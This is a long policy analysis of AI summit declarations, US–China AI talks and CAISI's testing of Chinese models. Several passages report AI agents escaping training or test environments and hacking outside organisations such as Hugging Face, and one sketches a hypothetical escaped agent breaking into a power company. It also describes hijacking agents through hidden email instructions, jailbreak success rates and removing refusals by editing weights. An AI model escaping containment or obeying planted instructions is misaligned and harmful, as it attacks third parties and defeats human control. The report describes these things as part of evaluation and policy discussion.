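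These are real harms, and a safety campaigner could have listed most of them. But when Vance discussed American AI, he described jobs and prosperity and saw regulation as the main threat to it. He treated danger as coming from other governments, which is geopolitical bias in the choice of harms, whether or not his claims about China are true.

The United States gave no official reasons for refusing to sign, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS says the Americans reportedly disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. That would fit the administration's domestic policy, as Trump had already ordered a campaign against diversity programmes.

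Britain had almost the opposite complaint. Twycross (2025), a government minister, wrote to a fellow peer that the government agreed with much of the statement but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and avoided harder questions about national security. Downing Street also said the text did not reflect its position on "opportunity and security" (LBC, *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns*, 2025).

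Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC, in *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, that it was hard to pinpoint what the British government disagreed with. One part of Britain's complaint was accurate, since the statement never mentions national security. But that omission is an odd reason to reject a text that commits nobody to anything, and Britain did not apply the same standard a year later in New Delhi.

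### Beijing's reply

China got good publicity from signing the summit's statement. The day after the summit, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China's signature showed a "positive attitude" toward global governance (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on February 12, 2025*, 2025). He was pleased that the statement mentioned the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He also said that China's work on a UN resolution about helping countries build AI capacity had won praise at the summit. The published statement acknowledges UN resolutions on AI but does not name China.

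A reporter from the news agency AFP then asked Guo about Vance's claims that authoritarian regimes used AI to control their citizens and subsidised cheap technology for export. Guo did not deny either claim. He objected to drawing lines by ideology, and said that China took AI safety seriously and wanted the technology to be open-source and more accessible.

The reply suited China's interests. Chinese companies were giving away models that Vance wanted other countries to avoid, so Beijing gained whenever a government chose AI based on price rather than ideology.

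### New Delhi, February 2026

India's summit was the first in the series held in a developing country. Its theme was impact, by which the organisers meant spreading AI's benefits. It also attracted investment, and India's technology minister expected more than $200 billion over two years, according to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026, Fortune).

The final text (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) does not contain the words "risk", "safety" or "catastrophic". In a short passage on "Secure and Trusted AI", the signatories recognise the importance of security and of voluntary measures led by industry. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the whole text. Much of the rest is about access to computing resources, skills, research and energy-efficient systems.

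In New Delhi, developers agreed to publish anonymous statistics on how people use their systems and to improve testing in languages in which AI works poorly. Better testing in Hindi or Swahili may well prevent harm, because safeguards that work in English can fail in other languages. But the New Delhi commitments include nothing like the promise companies made in Seoul to hold back a model that was too dangerous. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained that people had discussed loss of control and child safety urgently in the corridors, but that neither subject appeared in the official outcome.

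India's own guidelines had listed loss of control three months earlier, so India probably left it out of the declaration for diplomatic reasons.

An earlier draft, the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), gives some idea of when this happened. EU governments received it on 10 February, nine days before the date on the final declaration. The two versions differ only in spelling and small corrections, such as "complimentarily" changed to "complementarity". Both refer to sovereignty once, use the word "access" seven times and don't mention catastrophic risk.

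The draft is labelled "revised" on its cover page, so negotiators had presumably dealt with their main disagreements before then. Diplomats expected the declaration on Friday 20 February, but it came out late on Saturday. They didn't change its substance in the meantime.

By 21 February, 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). By the end of May, the Indian ministry listed 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Nigeria and South Africa, which had both signed in Paris, were not on the list.

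### Why Washington and Beijing could both endorse it

The New Delhi declaration contains almost nothing that either government had objected to before. The Paris statement had called for AI that was "inclusive" and "sustainable", endorsed work at the UN and mentioned gender equality. The New Delhi declaration omits all of this and does not use the word "governance".

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, led the American delegation. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he recalled with approval Vance's attempt to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity". The day before the declaration came out, he also said the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to ThePrint's *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

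Kratsios could say this and endorse the declaration the next day without contradicting himself, because the declaration doesn't govern anything. He opposed an international body with power over American companies, but he didn't oppose all rules. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* reports that he called regulatory and other frameworks a "necessity" and said the administration was working with Congress on a national one.

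Beijing's reasons have to be inferred from its earlier statements. In 2025 Guo had asked for open-source technology and wider access to AI, and the New Delhi text supports both. It also includes a promise to respect "national sovereignty", a principle that Chinese diplomats defend in almost every forum. The text placed fewer demands on China than the Paris statement, which China had signed, because it doesn't mention human rights.

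The word "sovereignty" is useful in a declaration because people mean different things by it. It appears once in this one, where it refers to letting each state decide for itself. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, told the summit that governments and hospitals needed control of the "turn-on and turn-off button" for their AI. Kratsios argued that "real AI sovereignty" meant using the best technology available, and offered to sell it. The title of the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) includes the American goals. A country that followed Kratsios's advice might get excellent AI without being able to control whether it stays on.

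Britain endorsed the declaration too. It had refused to endorse the Paris statement the year before, citing a lack of practical detail on global governance and the statement's treatment of national security. The new declaration has no more detail on governance and doesn't mention national security, so those reasons don't explain why Britain endorsed it. Britain made the same choice as the United States both times, though ministers may have decided that abstaining achieved nothing.

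### India joins Pax Silica

During the same summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance that aims to secure supplies of chips, AI equipment and rare earths. The State Department launched it in December 2025, and its members already included Japan, South Korea, Britain and Israel. Nolan describes its purpose as countering China's AI efforts.

Within a few days, India persuaded China to endorse the New Delhi declaration, which is about sharing AI with all humanity, and joined Pax Silica, a group that wants to depend less on China. India could honestly do both, because it needs chips and also wants to speak for developing countries. But the two agreements may not matter equally. The New Delhi declaration comes with a list of voluntary platforms. Pax Silica's declaration is also non-binding, yet by July the State Department was offering grants of $1 million to $50 million for projects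 such as a system to speed up shipments of chips and minerals.

### The summer of 2026

Governments held several separate meetings on AI the following summer. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the main ones and summarises a discussion of them among unnamed experts.

The G7, a group of rich democracies, met in the French town of Évian from 15 to 17 June. France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies to lunch with the leaders. It also brought in India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt as partners, but not China. The clearest result on AI was about children. The leaders called for chatbots that suit a user's age and for joint action against AI-generated sexual abuse material. In their texts, they did not mention the Hiroshima process, the G7's own scheme for companies to report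 how they manage AI risks, although officials had updated it a month earlier.

A week later the United States held a Pax Silica summit in Washington. Ten partners joined, including the EU and Germany, bringing the total to 24. Thirty-five countries, including the United States, also signed a statement in favour of a "pro-growth" approach to AI.

By the summer of 2026, many Pax Silica members were nervous about depending on the United States, according to the experts in Tanner and colleagues' account. The American government had held up Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and the members wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to such systems. Their worry resembled Vance's warning in Paris about depending on an authoritarian supplier, although their supplier was a democratic ally.

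The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. All 193 member states had a seat, and the discussion drew on the first report of the UN's scientific panel on AI. The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, instead of a senior official, and she spoke about adoption, growth and liberty. The EU's representative warned against a race to the bottom.

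China then hosted the World AI Conference in Shanghai from 17 to 20 July. China's planning agency published a collection of AI projects from more than 20 countries and an action plan for cooperation in eight areas, including computing, open ecosystems and security. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which will probably be based in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang had proposed the organization a year earlier, and Xi Jinping promoted it at the 2025 APEC summit, where the Americans skipped the leaders' meeting.

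No Western country signed the Shanghai agreement, and few African ones did. Some of the experts said the new organisation was for show and had no clear commitments. They may be right, but several of them made much the same complaint about Pax Silica, which had no public plan. One suggested that China has given poorer countries more practical help through free models than through diplomacy. Those models would be available even without a headquarters in Shanghai.

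Switzerland is due to host the next summit in the original series, in Geneva in 2027. After the Paris summit, some European officials told CSIS that they were thinking of asking for an end to the series so that governments could concentrate on existing bodies. The UN dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, and has no mandate beyond that.

### Did agreement widen because the content thinned?

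Across the four summits, governments may have won more signatures by saying less about danger. A simple word count supports this. The counts in the table include related words, such as "risk-based" and "accessible", which is why "access" scores eight for New Delhi.

| Text | Who endorsed it | "Risk" | "Catastrophic" or "severe" | "Access" | "Sovereignty" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | 18 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
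| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | 22 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund (May 2026) | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1 |

Counting words is crude, partly because the texts differ in length. But the list of countries that endorsed the New Delhi declaration suggests that it requires little of them, since it includes both Russia and Ukraine, as well as Iran and Israel.

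Much of the growth in signatures, however, comes from inviting more countries. Britain invited only about 30 countries to Bletchley, so the declaration could never have had 90 signatures. Every country listed as present agreed to it. In Paris, more than 100 countries took part, and many did not sign.

Seoul fits the theory better. The guest list was about the same size as at Bletchley, the text became more specific about dangerous models, and China did not sign. Paris fits badly, because its statement contained almost nothing about severe risks and the United States and Britain still did not sign. The Americans seem to have objected to the references to diversity, the environment and the UN, which have little to do with catastrophic AI. They signed in New Delhi because that statement left out those subjects as well.

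A better version of the theory is that hosts removed whatever a powerful country disliked, and that what powerful countries disliked changed over time. In 2023 the United States and China both signed a warning about catastrophic harm, even though the United States had been restricting China's access to advanced chips for a year. So rivalry alone did not make such a warning impossible. The biggest change between Bletchley and Paris was a new American administration that distrusted both international rules and talk of safety.

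Macron's government had chosen the theme of action and investment before Vance gave his speech, so he was arguing for a change that the French hosts had already begun to make. Countries that hoped to attract AI companies had their own reasons to talk about more optimistic subjects than catastrophe.

### Did a few rich states choose the safety agenda?

The other possible reading is that safety was never a shared priority, and that the later summits corrected a choice Britain and its partners had made for everyone else. Britain chose the theme and the guests at Bletchley. The ten countries in the testing session, which later signed the Seoul leaders' declaration, were all wealthy. A government whose citizens mostly don't use AI yet might reasonably have wanted to start with computers and electricity.

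Evidence from the UN supports part of this. Before the Geneva meeting, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only kind of participant to put building capacity first, while most of the others put safety first. When all 193 states were invited, governments as a whole apparently cared more about getting AI than about restraining it.

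But the same result counts against the idea that only rich governments care about safety. The participants from outside government, who included researchers, companies and campaigners, mostly disagreed with the officials. Ministers can get credit for opening a data centre before the next election but get little for preventing a disaster, which could explain why governments in both rich and poor countries rank safety lower than other people do.

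This reading also does not easily explain who took safety off the agenda. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all signed the ministers' statement in Seoul, which had long passages on weapons and on models that escape oversight. The shift towards opportunity began in Paris, under the French president and with loud support from the American vice president. India then went further, but it was following France and the United States, two of the rich countries that had been in the testing session at Bletchley.

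Developing countries gained from the change, since access gets more attention in the later texts. But they didn't need to give up the warnings to get that attention, because the Bletchley declaration had already covered both catastrophic harm and help for developing countries. A government that depends on foreign models also has a particular interest in whether they are safe, because it can't fix them itself.

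## What have the United States and China agreed on AI, and what have they refused?

The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI, also discuss it with each other outside the big summits. After each meeting, each government gives its own account of what the leaders agreed. These accounts overlap only partly, so an agreement is most certain when both governments report it.

### Geneva, May 2024

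The Biden administration and the Chinese government held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, say the talks stalled because Washington sent technical experts, led by White House and State Department officials, while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. The discussion drifted into politics and trade.

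This explanation is probably incomplete, because Chinese diplomats had reason to complain about the American chip restrictions to anyone they met. Accounts of the agenda also differ. MacCarthy and Schonander say the meeting focused on military uses of AI, while Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, in a chapter of Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), says it dealt with the technology's risks and with global governance.

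That November, Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither promise depended on the other, and that diplomats negotiated only when and how to announce them. A state that would never let a computer launch its missiles gives up nothing by saying so, and it may be reassured when its rival says the same.

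### Beijing, May 2026

MacCarthy and Schonander trace the revival of the talks to an announcement by the American company Anthropic on 7 April 2026. Anthropic said that its model Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws, and that it would not release the model to the public. It let selected organisations use Mythos to strengthen their systems. None of them was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access.

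Donald Trump visited Xi in Beijing five weeks later, on 14 and 15 May. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covers Boeing aircraft, soybeans, beef and poultry, but doesn't mention AI.

China announced the agreement in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026* (2026). Answering a question from the state broadcaster CCTV, Guo said the US and Chinese leaders had agreed to launch "government-to-government dialogue on AI", and that the two countries should promote AI's development and improve its governance.

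Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, confirmed the talks, saying the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors". Both governments said they would talk, but only Bessent gave the talks so narrow a purpose. A protocol against terrorists and criminals would not require either state to change its own AI programme, whereas an agreement on "governance" might.

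The White House may have left AI out of its fact sheet because the sheet was written for farmers and factory workers, whom the title mentions. Both governments also left out other subjects. The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) found that the White House didn't mention Taiwan, which the Chinese called the most important issue, and that Beijing didn't mention rare earths. Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026) called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity".

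### Washington, September 2026

Xi paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. This time, both governments included AI in their written accounts of the visit. The table compares the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), with the Chinese list in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

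| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits | An "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Emergencies | A communication channel for "SI incidents" | A communication channel for "AI incidents" |
| What to call the technology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

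Apart from the name, the accounts are so similar that diplomats probably negotiated the wording. The commitments are small, and AI is seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list. Xinhua also reports that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

Trump made clear before the meeting that he was not offering more, writing that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi did not say that in public. At the White House, he said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI's development "always under human control".

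After the meeting, Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and had a lead of at least a year, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He also said he was "not looking to open it up" to China. Xi sounded more cautious, but the Chinese list doesn't offer to slow or limit Chinese models either.

### One technology, two names

The Trump administration now calls all artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", or SI. Trump told reporters that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The new usage is confusing because researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human.

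The White House says Xi agreed to use the term, but Xinhua's list uses "AI" throughout, as does the Chinese account of the next meeting, in November. Perhaps Xi politely accepted that Americans would use their own word, and the White House reported this as an agreement. Neither Chinese account contradicts the White House's claim, but the Chinese government may not think the name is worth arguing over.

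The difference does little harm while the texts are a few lines long, but it would matter more in a binding agreement. A rule about "super intelligence" in weapons would cover a drone that recognises targets if the term means all AI, but no existing weapon if it has its usual meaning. A definition could solve this, but the two governments would have to agree on one.

### What the dialogue is for

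In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they should have "no illusions" about their differences.

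China seems willing to discuss testing. In The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems*, Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, notes that a new version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, released on 14 September, supports sharing information about risks across borders and cooperating on ways to evaluate models.

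American experts disagree about how much to ask for. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wants agreements that place "some constraints" on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, thinks the governments could define red lines for cyberattacks, biological weapons and the theft of models. MacCarthy and Schonander consider both plans too ambitious. They want specialists to exchange information on a short list of technical risks, with neither side making its precautions conditional on the other's.

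MacCarthy and Schonander's approach avoids the problem of verification because neither country makes a promise it could break. It also means that neither country would take any precaution it thought would make it lose the lead. They accept this for now, hoping that regular contact will build enough trust for red lines later. Brookings, which published their essay, has held unofficial talks on AI with Tsinghua since 2019, so both institutions have an interest in continuing such talks.

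### How an incident channel might work

A channel between the two governments could help keep an AI accident from being mistaken for an attack. Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, escapes from an American company's test and breaks into the computers of a Chinese power company. Chinese engineers trace the intrusion to servers in California, but can't tell whether a company lost control of a program or the American government ordered an attack. If American officials call first, explain the accident and help stop the agent, China has less reason to retaliate.

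AI agents have already caused accidents of this kind. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* describes a swarm of OpenAI models that broke out of their training environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Other models, including Google's Gemini and the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi-K3, also went beyond the limits of their tests. Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua scholar who attributed Amodei's proposals to commercial motives, agrees with many Americans about this danger. In her chapter of the collection, she warns that governments may increasingly mistake system failures for hostile acts.

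A phone call alone wouldn't show that the attack was an accident, because a government that had ordered it would say the same thing. The caller would probably have to share evidence, such as the agent's logs, which might reveal how the model works or where the company's security is weak. American officials probably couldn't do that without revealing at least a little of what Trump wants to keep closed.

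Neither government's September account defines "incident". Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asks in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether the term would include a stolen model, an intrusion by AI or a market crash. Including stolen models would be especially awkward because the two governments are quarrelling over distillation. If the definition covered distillation, American officials could use an emergency line to make trade complaints.

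Wu also asks who would staff each end of the channel. In July MacCarthy and Schonander mentioned a rumour that Beijing might send Cai Qi, one of the Communist Party's most senior leaders, to the dialogue. Triolo thinks a politician of that rank would help only if both delegations also included experts on AI and cyberattacks. The channel needs different people, who can respond at night and understand a technical report. Bessent has explained the American plans in public, but a treasury secretary is not an obvious choice for that job.

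It is also unclear how the governments would find out about an accident. Anthropic discovered only later that its models had compromised three organisations in July, and the September accounts don't say whether companies must report such events, or how quickly. Without a reporting rule, American officials might first hear about an escaped agent from Chinese officials.

Even the status of the plan is a little uncertain. In September both governments said they had agreed to establish a channel. By the November meeting, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described an agreement "in principle to explore" a way for them to notify each other, with its scope and operation still unclear.

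### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the APEC summit of Pacific economies. It was their third meeting that year. The Korea Times had taken the "next exchange" on AI to mean this meeting. If that is right, they had to cover AI in the same hour as trade, Taiwan and Iran, which left little time to compare methods of testing models.

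The best-known result concerns weapons. The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He counted this among the trip's main achievements, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

The Chinese account doesn't mention weapons. According to the summary in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and make sure AI "always remains under human control". Those words could cover a promise about military decisions, but Xi had used nearly the same ones in the summer and again in September, so they don't show that he agreed to anything new in Shenzhen.

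Trump gave a vaguer account than Bessent. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), an Epoch Times article, reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". The White House did not answer the newspaper's request for details before publication. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that, more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work.

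Bessent also described the promise in two ways, first as covering "any military decisions" and later in the interview as meaning that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved. The first version would rule out a defence system that shoots down missiles without waiting for an officer. The second would allow it, and might also let a general order an invasion and leave every later choice of target to machines. "Involved" is unclear too, since it could mean giving the order or only watching a screen.

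Both governments affirmed the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, which named a particular decision. The Shenzhen promise would cover far more if Beijing confirmed it and both governments defined its terms. In September Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, announced a new command for autonomous warfare. That doesn't break the promise, because a human can still order an autonomous drone to attack, but it makes the definition of "involved" more important.

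In the same interview, Bessent said that any AI-based attack Americans see comes from "the Chinese models, and they are dangerous". That summer, however, American models had accidentally broken into other organisations' systems, and Reddy notes in The Indian Express that Anthropic had reported malicious users of its own model, Claude. Bessent may be right that criminals favour Chinese models, which they can download and alter. But he blamed only Chinese models for attacks, a day after the two presidents had discussed common safeguards.

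### Trump's objection to global rules

Earlier that day in Shenzhen, Trump told the other APEC leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reported that he then said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Reddy reports that in September, Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had called for international cooperation at the UN General Assembly, and Trump had rejected it in his speech there.

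Other leaders at APEC disagreed with Trump. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk" and said it was "past time" to develop international frameworks. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasted Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation with Xi's call for human control.

Trump has rejected global rules on AI but has talked of joint regulations with China. These positions are compatible if his main objection is to international bodies setting the rules. Such a body could adopt rules that the United States dislikes, while a deal between two presidents needs his consent. His adviser Michael Kratsios had made a similar distinction in New Delhi.

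A two-country forum leaves out other people affected by AI accidents. The websites that OpenAI's agents hacked included an Australian government data portal. Australia's government had as much reason as China's to want a quick explanation, but it would not be able to use the channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up. Beijing's list also describes the channel as bilateral, even though China promotes a world organisation for AI in Shanghai.

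### Tighter chip limits in the same week

On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips. The new rules aim to stop Chinese companies from getting round the export controls by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and on 17 November Beijing threatened countermeasures if Washington went ahead.

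Both governments kept the dispute over chips out of the AI safety talks. The Straits Times noted that the Chinese account of the meeting doesn't mention chips. Bessent said afterwards that Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, the H200, was still the best that China could buy with a licence. He added that China was ordering few of them while it tried to develop its own.

Many American experts favor this separation of export controls from safety talks. MacCarthy and Schonander want export controls kept off the agenda because they think each side would otherwise use safety as leverage. McGuire supports much tighter controls but thinks they need not prevent cooperation on safety. Chinese officials might find the separation less natural, because the Americans are asking them to discuss the safety of advanced models while trying to make such models harder for China to build. So far Beijing has protested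 against the chip controls but kept talking about safety, which suggests that it thinks the talks are worth having.

### Do the talks matter?

One interpretation is that a few safety problems are serious enough for the two countries to cooperate on despite their rivalry. Neither government wants to start a conflict over a runaway program, and neither gains if terrorists get help with a biological weapon, which both can see without trusting each other. American and Chinese officials have discussed AI under two very different American presidents, and in November they did so despite a new round of chip restrictions.

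Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP, in the report carried by The Straits Times, that Trump's confidence in the American lead "gives him more leeway" to approve such talks. That would mean American support could weaken if China catches up, which is also when a dangerous accident in China would become more likely. Chan thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

The other interpretation is that the talks let both leaders look responsible without giving anything up. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* described Xi's September visit as "marked more by pomp than substance". The published accounts mention no requirement for either country to delay a model, inspect a laboratory or tell the other about an accident by a deadline. Trump could tell voters he had discussed safety, and Xi could appear as the more cautious statesman, while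 their companies carried on as before.

The evidence so far fits the second interpretation somewhat better, since the governments have announced an emergency channel but haven't said who will answer it. Even so, the channel could prevent a disastrous mistake, and it takes little effort and slows nobody down. Neither government said the channel would limit AI development, so it would be unfair to dismiss it for not doing so.

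Sun Chenghao proposes judging the leaders' agreements by whether officials can turn them into working arrangements that don't need a president to settle every dispute. For the channel, that would mean defining an incident, designating offices in both capitals and holding a rehearsal. Stronger evidence would be a government using the channel to report an embarrassing accident by one of its own companies, because a government that only wanted good publicity would prefer to keep quiet.

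Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Tariffs are likely to take up much of their time, since they still have to settle import duty cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

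## When a government tests a rival's AI, is the result science or diplomacy?

Between September 2025 and July 2026, the US testing body CAISI published five evaluations of Chinese AI models. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration had told CAISI to examine China's frontier models. The government therefore chose the target before anyone ran a test, which is a reason to check the results carefully.

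A tester's loyalties can affect an evaluation in several ways. The test may not measure what readers think it measures, or the tester may pick models that make one side look worse. Officials may describe the results in loaded terms, and someone may propose a remedy that the results don't justify.

### The DeepSeek evaluation of 2025

CAISI's first report came out on 30 September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the testers compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). They used 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of them and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity.

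The testers also tried to hijack AI agents. For example, an agent sorting someone's email might open a message containing a hidden instruction to send the user's password to a stranger. A secure agent would ignore the instruction. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those built on American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

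Another test used jailbreaks, requests worded to get past a model's safeguards. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8%. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

The jailbreaking gap is so wide that a different choice of questions probably wouldn't close it. The hijacking figure is harder to interpret without the underlying rates. "Twelve times more likely" could mean 60% versus 5%, which would make DeepSeek's agents unfit to handle email, or 1.2% versus 0.1%, which many businesses might accept.

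Lutnick, the commerce secretary, introduced the report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". That claim went well beyond the evidence, because the only foreign models CAISI had tested came from one Chinese company, and none were French or South Korean. South China Morning Post's *Tech war* repeated his label, "adversary AI", to describe how the whole report treated Chinese models.

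### What the narrative score measures

To measure political bias, CAISI wrote questions about Chinese history and politics. The first version had 190, according to iHLS, an Israeli security news site. The testers listed the Communist Party's talking points on each subject and checked how many a model's answer agreed with. CAISI calls the average percentage the "CCP alignment score". For example, if the testers listed four claims about a protest, such as that foreigners organised it, and the model's answer agreed with one, the answer would score 25%.

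In the 2025 report, DeepSeek's V3.1 repeated 5% of the talking points in English and 12% in Chinese, while the American models repeated 2 to 3%, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The difference is real, but "four times as many" may suggest a model that constantly recites propaganda, when V3.1 avoided about 95% of the talking points in English.

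In December 2025 CAISI published scores for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking model. In Chinese, its answers agreed with about 26% of the talking points, compared with only 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had enlarged the set of questions and warned that the new scores were not comparable with the old ones, so the difference between the earlier 12% and the new 26% does not show that Chinese models are becoming more partisan.

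The score can show that one model repeats the party's claims more than another on these subjects and in a given language, but not how often users see such claims, because somebody debugging a website rarely asks about Tiananmen Square. It may also miss some censorship, because a model that refuses to answer a question might repeat no talking points. Researchers therefore need to count refusals too.

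A 2026 study in PNAS Nexus, summarised in CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*, put 145 politically sensitive questions to nine models. Chinese models refused to answer between 30 and 60% of the time, compared with between 0 and 3% for Western models. When the Chinese models did answer, they wrote less, and they sometimes disputed the question, left out key facts or made facts up. The study used different questions and a different measure from CAISI's, so it provides independent support for CAISI's general finding.

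### Censorship that reaches other countries' politics

CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, is concerned with how a model's political training affects its answers on subjects its censors may not have had in mind. It cites a 2025 study that found Communist Party slogans in DeepSeek-R1's answers even outside political contexts. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* describes three European assessments in which leading Chinese models distorted information about other countries, including information about Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

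It also describes a chatbot in Uganda that developers built by fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen-3 model, which means training it further for a new purpose. The China Media Project, a research group, found that the chatbot repeated Beijing's preferred account of China and softened criticism of Uganda's own government. It seems unlikely that anyone in Beijing wrote instructions about Ugandan politics. The model may instead have learned to be careful about criticising governments, which would be bad for Ugandans whether or not China intended it, and their government has little reason to object.

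Spillover from political training might even affect computer code. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that when the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike mentioned subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, DeepSeek-R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws. This could be an accidental effect of the model's political training, and doesn't show that DeepSeek planned it. Intended or not, such flaws make a company's software easier to break into.

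Developers who build on an open-weight model can try to train the censorship out. According to the Jamestown Foundation, some firms attempted this when they deployed a DeepSeek model outside China. Users can also edit the weights to stop a model from refusing requests, a technique CAISI calls abliteration. This should work on refusals to discuss Tiananmen as well as refusals to write malware, but it would not correct slanted or false answers. The Ugandan chatbot shows that fine-tuning for another purpose doesn't necessarily remove the bias.

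Testing the original model therefore reveals little about any particular product made from it. A government worried about propaganda would have to test the chatbot its citizens use.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

In May 2026, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results put it level with American models that were two months old.

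CAISI borrowed its method, item response theory, from school examinations. The models are the students and the tasks are the exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

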